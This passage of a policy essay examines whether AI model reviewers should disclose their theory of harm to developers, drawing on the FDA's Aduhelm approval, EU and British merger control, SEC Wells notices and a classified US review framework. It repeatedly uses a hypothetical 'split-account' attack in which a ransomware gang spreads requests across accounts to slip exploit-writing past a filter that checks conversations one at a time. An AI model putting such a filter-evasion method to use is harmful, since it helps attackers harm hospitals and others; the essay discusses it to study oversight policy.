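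Now suppose that closeness to the developers makes the reviewers easier to persuade, and they abandon 60% of the right theories. They still abandon 56 wrong ones, but now also 18 right ones, and the share becomes 18 out of 74, or 24%. In general, if reviewers abandon a share *a* of the wrong theories and a share *b* of the right ones,

P(right | abandoned) = 0.3*b* / (0.3*b* + 0.7*a*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is 30%, the same as before the meeting. The developer's arguments then carry no information, however persuasive they sound.

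When reviewers abandon a theory, they avoid a pointless test if it was wrong but miss a danger if it was right. The independent reviewers avoid 56 tests and miss 9 dangers, or about six tests avoided for each danger missed, compared with about three for the close reviewers. If the danger is that hospitals lose their patient records for two weeks, missing it is surely worse than running six pointless tests. Reviewers with time to test everything should therefore not drop a theory because of a conversation alone.

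But reviewers rarely have that much time. Suppose they can test only 35 of the 100 theories, and testing a correct theory always confirms it. Without meetings, they choose the 35 at random. With meetings, they first test the theories they still believe, then use any remaining time on the ones they abandoned.

| | No meetings | Meetings, independent reviewers | Meetings, close reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
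| Right theories abandoned | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Share of abandoned theories that were right | – | 14% | 24% |
| Share of remaining theories that are right | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| Dangers found with time for 35 tests | 10 or 11 | 21 | 14 |

Reviewers who are close to the developers lose most of the benefit of the meetings, but they still find more dangers than reviewers who met nobody. This depends on the developers being better at refuting wrong theories than right ones. A meeting is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first, and the riskiest way to use it is to justify skipping a test.

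Reviewers would also find it hard to notice that they had become too close to the developer. They would abandon 74 theories out of 100 instead of 65, so a team that formed ten theories a year would drop about one more each year. Each decision to drop a theory would probably feel like learning something from an expert.

### The FDA and Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. Just over two years later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Congressional staff spent 18 months investigating the approval. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the resulting report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes how the FDA and Biogen worked together unusually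 closely.

The collaboration began at a conference in Philadelphia, where Biogen's head of research shared findings from the stopped trials with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office. The FDA told the investigators that such conversations were commonplace. At a formal meeting in June 2019, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyze the data together. The data were incomplete and partly contradictory, since only one of the two trials seemed to show a benefit.

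Over the following year, FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of a joint working group. The investigators found no official record of at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges. An FDA reviewer told them that Biogen kept the records of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. The FDA's files showed only 13 meetings with Biogen, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA’s fast-track drug approvals*.

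Some FDA statisticians doubted that the drug worked. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians around October, after they had raised their concerns.

The FDA then had to present the evidence to a committee of outside experts. It normally writes its own briefing document and the company writes another, but this time they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the agency's responses to its arguments. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's section. The statisticians got the draft two or three days before they had to comment, at least a month after their colleagues had started writing it with Biogen.

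None of the 11 outside experts recommended approval when they met in November 2020. An internal FDA council also gave unfavorable advice in April 2021. Within three weeks, officials turned instead to accelerated approval, which requires a company to show only an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Dunn had told the experts in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency did not consult them again. It approved the drug on 7 June 2021 over the objection of the head of its biostatistics office.

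Three of the outside experts resigned in protest. In April 2022 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected sales of up to $18 billion a year but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. It withdrew Aduhelm in January 2024 (Healthcare Brew, 2025).

### Whether the company captured the agency

The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce showed that the FDA broke its own record-keeping rules, worked inappropriately with Biogen on the briefing document and did not properly represent its statisticians' views. They did not show that Biogen changed officials' minds, or that the FDA would have rejected the drug if it had met with Biogen less often.

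Officials' enthusiasm may have led to the meetings rather than resulted from them. FDA staff who later reviewed the case defended the decision to work with Biogen by citing Dunn's view that one of the trials might be "a home run". The congressional investigators replied that the FDA did not yet have the analysis to support that view when it agreed to collaborate. If so, Dunn was too optimistic at the start, which can happen without a company's influence.

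Shapiro also warns, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, that it can be hard to tell whether a company has captured an agency. An agency that adopts a policy the industry likes may have judged the question correctly. Shapiro considers the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill an easier case because the agency plainly failed to protect the public and the companies had considerable influence over it.

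The FDA's internal review found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but judged the contacts before Biogen's application appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment. The agency told Fortune (2022) that frequent contact with companies is its job and gives it the information it needs to make decisions.

In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked for similar problems across 24 accelerated approvals, for which the FDA generally expects more meetings with companies than usual. Only three, including aducanumab, raised such concerns, even though the investigators had deliberately included ten drugs that people they interviewed found worrying. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) adds that the investigators found no malfeasance or systemic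 problems. They did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right, so the result shows little more than that close contact often occurs without obvious procedural problems.

Nobody had to persuade the statisticians in the Biogen case. They kept their doubts, but the people working with the company carried on without them. The same can happen in a model review. If the tester who believes in the split-account attack is no longer invited to meetings with the developer, the theory can drop out of the review without anyone having refuted it.

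More than a hundred contacts with the FDA did not make Biogen candid. FDA officials suggested a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only patients at an early stage. Biogen's specialists worried about the lack of evidence for other patients and thought the company might lose credibility. Yet an internal document recorded that Biogen had no plan to object, and the investigators found no sign that it had told the FDA about these worries. Biogen apparently did not correct a mistake that was in its favor, although supporters of sharing expect companies to correct a regulator's mistakes.

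The FDA and Biogen both hoped the drug would work, whereas an AI reviewer with a theory of harm starts out suspicious, and the developer wants to dispel that suspicion. The Biogen case is therefore better evidence of how a shared outlook affects reviewers than of how well they resist a determined rebuttal.

### Theories that nobody outside has challenged

A reviewer who doesn't discuss the theory with the developer can still be biased. People who have formed a theory tend to look for evidence that supports it and to interpret unclear results in its favor, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A reviewer who has spent two weeks on the ransomware theory and told a superior about it might also be embarrassed to give it up.

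Suppose the testers open a dozen accounts and the developer's staff close nine of them within a day. The reviewer concludes that a gang could finish the job with the remaining three. An engineer who heard this might point out that those three were on a list of accounts the fraud team ignores, because the developer had set them up for the government's testers. The test would then not show what a real gang could do. A reviewer who never describes the theory may never hear this, and the finding will look like confirmation of the theory.

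Competition authorities, where the term "theory of harm" originated, have faced complaints about bias for years. Marsden (2021), in *Enhancing case decision-making*, writes that changes to the British system have followed loud and sustained complaints, including that enforcement was "riddled with confirmation bias". When the government created the Competition and Markets Authority in 2014, it considered making the authority prove its cases before a tribunal, but chose to keep decisions inside the authority and have people other than the investigators make them.

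One senior official now oversees a case until the authority formally sets out its objections. A new group of at least two people, usually three, then takes over and decides the case. The group includes an independent member and excludes the official who oversaw the investigation. Other British regulators went further, and the Financial Conduct Authority gives these decisions to three panel members and no staff.

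The European Commission has kept investigation and decision closer together, but it uses a separate team of economists and devil's advocates, who argue against a case from the inside. Marsden thinks such checks make decisions more robust but slower, and do not amount to real independence.

This is evidence that governments have taken confirmation bias seriously, but it doesn't show how common the bias is. Companies under investigation have a reason to call investigators biased. Marsden argues for reform and gives no figures on how many cases were wrong before or after the British changes.

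Even so, the bias could matter a great deal. Suppose the reviewers have time to test all 100 theories, but their bias leads them to see confirmation in three of every seven wrong theories they test. Without meetings, they report the 30 real dangers and 30 false ones. If independent reviewers meet the developers and then test only the theories they still believe, they report 21 real dangers and 6 false ones. Close reviewers report 12 real dangers and 6 false ones.

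Regulators who keep their theory secret therefore find the most dangers in this example, but half of their warnings are wrong. Someone who worries only about capture would miss this problem. Each false warning may delay a useful product, and officials who have seen several may ignore the next warning even if it is right.

A panel of colleagues could challenge the theory's reasoning without telling the developer anything. It could ask what result would have changed the reviewer's mind, or whether three surviving accounts are enough for an attack. But it would not know about the fraud team's list. Because only the developer can correct some of the facts, a panel reduces the need for early disclosure but doesn't remove it.

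The panel also needs some authority. The FDA's many critics in the aducanumab case, including its statisticians, the outside experts and the internal council, could only give advice. British decision groups, by contrast, can reject the investigators' case. After a 2022 law created a council to oversee accelerated approvals, the HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA did carry out a separate recommendation to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

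### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Outside evaluators of AI models are in a weaker position than the FDA, whose approval a drug company needs to sell its product in the United States. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators usually have access to a model because the developer has agreed to the evaluation or is paying for it. Either way, the developer controls the terms. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time. Some of the paper's authors have an interest in the subject because they work for organizations that promote independent evaluation, but the voluntary agreements themselves make the dependence clear.

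In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" access. This could solve much of the information problem, because an evaluator sitting near the fraud team would soon learn that the team compares accounts. It would also make evaluators and developers more likely to share an outlook. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on the developers' terms will come to seem normal, and note that disputes over what evaluators may publish have already begun.

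CAISI is not much better protected. It also relies on voluntary agreements, and Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that it had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide it. An agency in that position may want to show that companies are glad to work with it. If its reviewers know they must present their theory to the developer in the first week, they may choose one the developer won't mind hearing.

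The dependence is partly mutual, because developers have some reason to keep officials satisfied. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market with a single letter, and Anthropic afterwards offered government testers more access. But a different part of the department from CAISI has the power to send such letters, and a CAISI tester who wants account logs can hardly threaten export controls to get them.

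A legal duty to accept reviews would help more, because the reviewer could disclose an unwelcome theory without risking the next invitation. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. California's new law sets up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. A legal duty wouldn't reduce overload, and regular audits by the same people could still produce a shared outlook.

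### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and also decides which models meet it. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu criticized this double role. It risks confirmation bias more than capture by developers. Suppose NSA specialists base the threshold on finding unknown software flaws because they believe that is the hardest part of an attack. A model that finds many flaws will then count as dangerous. Officials may take this as proof that they were right to worry, even though the test didn't measure whether an attacker could use the flaws. Those who wrote the standard are unlikely to be the first to notice this omission.

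Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and expert staff. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

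These assessors could challenge a theory that the NSA cannot safely show to a developer, so the proposal is more useful here than a meeting would be. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the centers depend on government sponsors, so the assessors would be much less independent of the officials whose reasoning they were checking than of Anthropic or OpenAI. They also would not know how a particular developer's fraud team works unless someone asked.

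### Political pressure on CAISI

Reviewers can lose their independence to politicians as well as to companies. In 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. By the autumn, CAISI staff were reportedly answering informally to a White House office.

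A government has good reason to ask whether a reviewer is too close to a former employer. Someone who spent years at Anthropic may share its view of which risks are serious. But most of the people who best understand these models have worked for the companies that build them. If CAISI cannot hire them, its staff will rely more on developers to explain the technology, which will also make them close to the companies they review. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic also makes it hard to tell whether officials feared favoritism or disliked the company.

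Pressure from the White House could lead reviewers to adopt a theory of harm against a company that is out of favor, or to drop one against a company that is not. Keeping the theory from developers wouldn't prevent this, because the White House can learn it from its own staff. Hostility toward a developer would also make meetings with it less useful. If reviewers distrusted the developer so much that they gave up only 40% of their wrong theories after hearing from it, 42 out of 70 would remain instead of 14, even if the developer had answered every one correctly.

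## Who is told: classified criteria and selective previews

Suppose a second company also sells a model that can write exploits, and its filter also checks conversations one at a time. If the reviewer describes the split-account attack only to the first company, the ransomware gang can use the second company's model instead, and the hospitals are no safer.

Officials could instead describe the attack to every developer with a comparable model, or to the public. An argument for one of these policies may also be an argument against another.

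| Who hears the theory | Fairness between competitors | Public scrutiny | Danger of informing attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under review | Rivals with the same weakness get no warning | None until someone publishes the findings | Lowest, if the company can keep a secret |
| All developers of comparable models | Equal, provided officials include the small ones | Little, since only companies can object | Grows with each company told |
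| The public | Equal | Outside experts can look for mistakes | Highest |

A theory about one model also contains facts about its developer. If officials told every developer that the first company's filter misses split attacks, competitors could use this to win customers. Officials could omit the name and describe the weakness in general terms, but that would do little to hide the company's identity if only its product had the weakness.

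Regulators can safely tell the public the risk area, but an explanation of how the harm could happen is mainly useful to developers, who can prevent it.

### The framework under Executive Order 14409

The White House took a fourth course with the framework for its voluntary reviews, telling some developers about it. The framework sets out a procedure and may contain no theory of harm about any particular model, so the case is only indirect evidence about sharing one. But officials still had to decide which companies to tell how the government reviews models.

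The agencies finished by the deadline of 1 August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this two days later without giving details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials briefed a handful of technology companies on 4 August, told them the White House would not publish the framework, and mentioned a public event to promote it later that month.

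Accounts differ on how early the largest companies saw the framework. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On the day of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the draft was incomplete.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations. Open-source companies, which let anyone download their models, may have been left out because the framework does not cover those models. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. The nonprofit sued to obtain the framework,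 and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites an Axios report headlined "White House Excludes Open Models from AI Framework".

If so, the companies left out include those that most need an early warning. A developer that sells access to a model can improve the filter after release or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither, so it can act on a reviewer's concern only before release.

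Smaller companies with closed models have a different problem. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government could let companies say their models had completed the 30-day security review. Companies that missed the review because they never heard its terms could then lose customers to those that completed it.

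De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organizations have early access to models, with no published criteria for getting it. A bank with early access can use a new model to find flaws in its own systems weeks before banks without it.

### The coalition letter and the White House's reasons

On 9 September, 28 organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

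The signatories argued that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and lead to regulatory capture. If only a few large companies know the rules, only they can suggest changes, and they are unlikely to suggest any that help their rivals. This could happen without the repeated contact that worries critics of close collaboration. The signatories did not name a developer that had already lost business, so the harm to competition is still a prediction.

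They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it considered its own AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI to banking, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation. Similarly, if auditors under the White House Accord don't know the government's threshold, they can't tell a board how close its model is to crossing it.

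The White House has given little explanation and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. It argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Classified information is a good reason to withhold the tests. As for the unclassified material, a spokesperson said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

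Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, sued on 1 September, and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter of 30 October in which the government refused to release 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had taken those names from confidential customer lists. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security"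 and that it could not separate out any part for release.

The national security exemption covers only classified records, but reports in August described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the reports may have been wrong. It is also hard to believe that releasing every sentence in the seven pages would endanger the country, since the order already makes the main terms public, including the 30-day limit. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

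The White House has since published other documents, including the Accord and the statement of 3 December on its deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the statement repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials published this conclusion without the evidence behind it, so a bank could find it reassuring but could not check it.

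The framework may still become public through Congress, which Democrats will control from January. They have already complained that the administration was slow to explain a series of technology outages, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The official replaced was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had implemented the June order.

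### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Developers who weren't briefed could once learn something about the government's thinking from CAISI's published assessments. De Mooy relays a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing them. The Associated Press later found that the center had stopped publishing its research, but that finding does not show who ordered the halt or when.

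These reports avoided much of the difficulty of sharing a theory before a review because they came out after testing, when the developer could no longer prepare for that test. Other developers could see which attacks the testers had tried and what counted as a bad result, and academics could question the method. The reports might also have given attackers ideas, but CAISI could have left out a weakness until the developer had fixed it.

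### What a theory can give away

The government has a better case for keeping a detailed theory of harm secret than for keeping a procedure secret. The split-account theory is a plan for getting past a filter. Many criminals would think of it on their own, so publishing it might not help them much. Publishing a theory about a biological weapon could be much more dangerous, because it might reveal the step at which amateurs usually fail and how a model could get them past it.

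A theory may also reveal how the government knows something. If the police learned from an informant that the ransomware gang has nobody who can write new exploits, the gang's leaders might work out from the theory who had talked. American law takes this danger into account. In *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), as summarized by the Department of Justice, the main issue was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

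Protecting the informant doesn't justify hiding the whole theory. Officials could warn the developer about split accounts without naming the gang or explaining how they know about it.

Even if officials trust a company's executives, its staff or systems may leak the theory. A shared document could reach hundreds of employees and contractors, as well as any AI agents that the company lets search its files. Semafor noted that OpenAI reported two more security breaches hours after the 4 August briefing. Semafor did not suggest that the breaches exposed anything about the framework, but they show that a leading developer cannot guarantee secrecy.

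The risk grows with the number of companies. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the theory, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* companies does so is

P(leak) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each company independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten companies and 45% with thirty. When only one company knows, officials can also guess where a leak came from, which gives that company a reason to be careful.

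But telling more companies also reduces the damage from a leak, because those with the weakness can fix it. If all thirty have fixed it before the theory leaks, the gang learns about an attack that no longer works. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw, allow time for a repair and then publish. Officials could likewise tell the developer under review first, then others with the same weakness, and finally the public, though they might never publish a theory about a biological weapon.

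### Published limits and secret methods

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some of the technical detail should stay classified. But she wants the government to state publicly which kinds of capability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides. She argues that it can do this and still protect its methods. For decades, the American government published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

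Key length is unusually easy to regulate. An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes 256 times as long for a 64-bit key as for a 56-bit key. If the limit is 56 bits, engineers can check a design against it before they build anything, and they will all get the same answer. Publishing the limit doesn't help anyone break the encryption, although foreign buyers might suspect that American agencies can already break anything below it.

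An AI developer cannot count a model's ability to write exploits in the same way. The developer learns of this ability only during or after training, and further training can change it. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing a working exploit for a given program on each independent attempt. With one attempt per program, the testers can expect exploits for about one program in ten. With 20 attempts, the chance for each program rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so they can expect exploits for about nine in ten.

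A published limit of three programs in ten would therefore mean little unless officials also published the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the difficulty of the programs. That would disclose part of the assessment method, which the export-control rules kept secret.

Computing power is more like key length. Earlier federal rules used a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

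6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer would know before training that this was just under 10²⁶ and that 17 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold, so it might decide that 15 trillion were enough. De Mooy recognizes this problem. She adds that better methods get more out of the same computing power, and that extra training after the main run can change what a model can do at little cost. She therefore regards computing power as a way to decide which models to look at, not as a measure of danger.

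Her comparison is a good argument for that first step, but a much weaker one for publishing the exact capability limit. The government could announce that developers should ask about any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and any model trained specifically to find software flaws. The NSA would still run classified tests to decide which models were covered. A small developer would know to call before finishing its training run, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

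De Mooy's other proposals don't depend on the comparison with encryption. She would let a developer release its model when the review period ended unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The developer would get a written account of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Such figures probably wouldn't help a ransomware gang.

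### Briefing people with security clearances

If a theory is too sensitive to send to a company, officials could describe it in a secure room to a few employees with security clearances, who would leave without a copy. This should be practical for the developers that already let CAISI test their models in classified settings.

Briefing only a cleared employee is less useful for correcting the reviewer's mistakes. That person is likely to be a security executive, while the people who know about the account comparisons work on the fraud team. The executive cannot repeat the theory to them. The executive might think to ask whether anyone links accounts, but the fraud team still would not see the whole path. Engineers also cannot fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

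Intelligence agencies partly solve this by writing some reports with a "tear line". The text below the line gives the substance without revealing the source, so the agencies can share that part more widely. In the ransomware theory, the gang's name and the informant's account would go above the line and the split-account attack below it. The fraud team needs only the lower part. This doesn't help when the path to harm is itself the secret, as it would be for a biological weapon.

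A company with no cleared staff would miss even the oral briefing. Its employees cannot apply for clearances without a government sponsor, and the investigation can take months, while the review lasts at most 30 days. Foreign citizens generally cannot hold American clearances, and the industry employs many of them. The clearance requirement would be a better reason for briefing only some companies than the one officials gave in August, but the large American developers would still hear the theory while many small or foreign ones would not.

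The government could sponsor security clearances for one or two people at any American developer that plans to train a model above the public computing threshold. If it started when the company began planning, the clearances might be ready in time for the review. For a company with nobody eligible, it could lend a cleared specialist from a federally funded research center, who would read the theory and then work with the company's engineers. The specialist would first have to spend some of the 30 days learning how the company's safeguards worked.

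## When other authorities must reveal their provisional case

American officials decide how much of their theory of harm to tell a developer before they test its model. Competition authorities and securities regulators usually have less freedom, because law or settled policy generally requires them to show a company their case before they act against it. The European Union has extended this duty to some decisions about AI models.

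But a reviewer who withheld the ransomware theory until testing was over would break few of these rules, because most of them apply once officials have gathered the facts and are about to decide against the company.

### Merger control

Companies planning a large merger in the EU have to notify the European Commission and wait for its decision. The initial review takes 25 working days, and most reviews end there. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of at least 90 working days.

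The companies often first hear the theory of harm in conversation. The Commission's guidelines on merger procedure offer them voluntary "state-of-play" meetings at up to five points. One comes about three weeks after notification if serious doubts look likely, and another within two weeks of the start of the second phase. The others come before the Commission sends formal objections, after the companies reply to them, and before national authorities give their opinion. Officials use the meetings to explain their concerns while the companies can still correct a fact or offer to sell part of the business.

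The binding duty to disclose comes later, under Article 18 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows the Commission to base a decision only on objections that the companies have had a chance to answer. The Commission therefore sends them a statement of objections, which sets out the alleged harm and the evidence in detail. The companies can then read the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission withholds its internal documents and other companies' business secrets.

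Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) puts its concerns in writing sooner. The first phase of its merger review lasts up to 40 working days. If officials think the merger might substantially reduce competition, they send the companies an issues letter describing each theory of harm and the main evidence for it. The companies can answer in writing and at a meeting. The letter sets out the case for a deeper investigation and is not a provisional decision. In the second phase, an independent group publishes an interim report with its provisional view, and the companies respond before the group decides. The companies don't get the whole file, but the CMA sometimes lets their outside lawyers and economists see confidential figures that the companies can't see.

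American practice is looser, partly because the agencies need a court order to stop a deal from closing. Companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and generally wait 30 days. If an agency wants more information, it sends a "second request", a long demand for documents and data, and the companies usually have to wait another 30 days after complying. Staff often tell the companies' lawyers what worries them, and the lawyers can usually meet senior officials before the agency sues, but no rule entitles the companies to a statement of objections. They see the formal case when the agency files its complaint, and can then demand the evidence through the court's procedures.

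The British issues letter looks most like an early disclosure of a theory of harm in an AI review. Companies can use it to correct the theory before the longer investigation, but officials write it after much of their fact-finding, including weeks of reading the companies' documents and questioning their customers and rivals.

### UPS and TNT

*Economists Must Respect Due Process Too!* (Killick, 2017) recounts how the delivery company UPS notified the Commission on 15 June 2012 of its plan to buy a Dutch rival, TNT Express. The Commission worried about express deliveries of small parcels between European countries, where few companies had large networks. Its economists built a price-concentration model, which estimates how much higher prices are where fewer companies compete and uses the result to predict how a merger would affect prices.

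UPS saw one version of the model in the statement of objections and discussed others with officials. The law firm Morais Leitão notes that the version used in the final decision differed materially from all of them. The Commission prohibited the deal on 30 January 2013 because it found that the deal would significantly harm competition in 15 countries.

One change was in how the economists measured concentration. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, found that the economists had used a measure that changes in steps when estimating the effect of concentration on prices, but one that changes smoothly when predicting the effect of the merger.

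An example with invented numbers shows why UPS might have wanted to comment. Suppose the merger would raise concentration in one country from 0.40 to 0.48. If the model assumes that prices jump only when concentration passes 0.50, it predicts no increase. If it assumes that prices rise by 1% for every 0.02 rise in concentration, it predicts an increase of 4%. UPS's economists would want to know which assumption the Commission had used at each stage, and why.

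The Commission's economists settled on the final version on 21 November 2012, more than two months before the decision, but the Commission did not show it to UPS. The General Court annulled the prohibition in March 2017. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost (*Judgment in Case C-265/17 P Commission v United Parcel Service*, 2019).

The judges accepted that merger control has to be quick, but held that the Commission may not change the substance of an economic model after sending its objections unless it tells the companies and lets them comment. UPS only had to show that it had lost a chance, even a slight one, to defend itself better, not that its comments would have changed the decision. The court's adviser, Juliane Kokott, called the case "a textbook example of the issues arising" (De Backer, 2019, *The European Court of Justice's Judgment In Case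 C-265/17 P*).

UPS won its case too late to buy TNT, which FedEx had bought in 2016. UPS sued the Commission for about €1.7 billion, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not shown that the Commission's mistake caused its losses.

The case is strong evidence of what fairness requires in EU merger control, but weak evidence that disclosure improves decisions, because the judges did not have to decide whether UPS was right about the model. *Return to sender*, by economists at Oxera, describes the failing as fairly technical, though not negligible.

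An AI reviewer could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose the reviewer tells the developer that testers will try once to get an exploit for each of ten programs, but in the third week the testers decide to try 20 times. The extra attempts could turn a good result into a bad one, even though the model is the same. Under the UPS rule, the reviewer would have to tell the developer about the new method and consider its comments. It is much less clear that the reviewer would have to name the ten programs.

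However, if the rule requires another round of comments for every improvement to a test, reviewers with little time may keep using a test they know is poor.

### The Wells notice

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, shows people its provisional case through a Wells notice. Staff send the notice near the end of an investigation to anyone they expect to recommend charges against. The recipient can reply before the SEC's commissioners decide whether to bring the case. The procedure is named after John Wells, who chaired the committee that proposed it in 1972.

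For years, these notices typically gave recipients little more than legal citations and a partial list of possible penalties, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rewrites The Rulebook*. Recipients often had only two weeks to answer, and staff sometimes kept the answers from the commissioners if the charges had since changed.

In a speech on 7 October 2025, *Keynote Address At The 25th Annual A.A. Sommer, Jr. Lecture*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2025) promised recipients at least four weeks to reply and told staff to give them enough information to understand the charges and the evidence. On 24 February 2026, the SEC revised its enforcement manual to match. Staff should now tell recipients about "salient, probative evidence" that they may not know of and make reasonable efforts to let them read the file, according to Cooley's *Updated SEC Enforcement Manual Emphasizes Engagement and Transparency* (2026).

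According to *Why The Wells Process Is No Longer A One-Sided Exercise* (Ram, 2026), which draws on remarks by SEC officials, the recipient of a Wells notice in a fraud case should generally see the statements that staff consider false, documents suggesting that the recipient knew they were false, evidence that the falsehoods mattered to investors, and witness testimony. The SEC does not extend this expectation to people who have obstructed the investigation.

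Lawyers disagree about how much detail the SEC's notices now give. ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017* states that a notice must name the specific charges and the kinds of penalty or other relief that staff intend to recommend. Astarita, in *SEC Enforcement Manual*, complains that the revision does nothing about notices that give no details of the charges. Both could be right if a notice names the law but does not explain how staff think the recipient broke it.

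Staff still keep a good deal back. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Securities and Exchange Commission Announces Important Revisions to Enforcement Manual* (2026), they grant access to the file case by case and withhold documents that involve whistleblowers. They may also withhold evidence to protect a witness, a trade secret or an ongoing investigation. They don't have to hand over everything that helps the recipient, so Ram warns defense lawyers not to assume they have seen all the favorable evidence. Mondaq's *Navigating The SEC's New Wells Process* points out that the four weeks start with the notice, even if the evidence arrives later.

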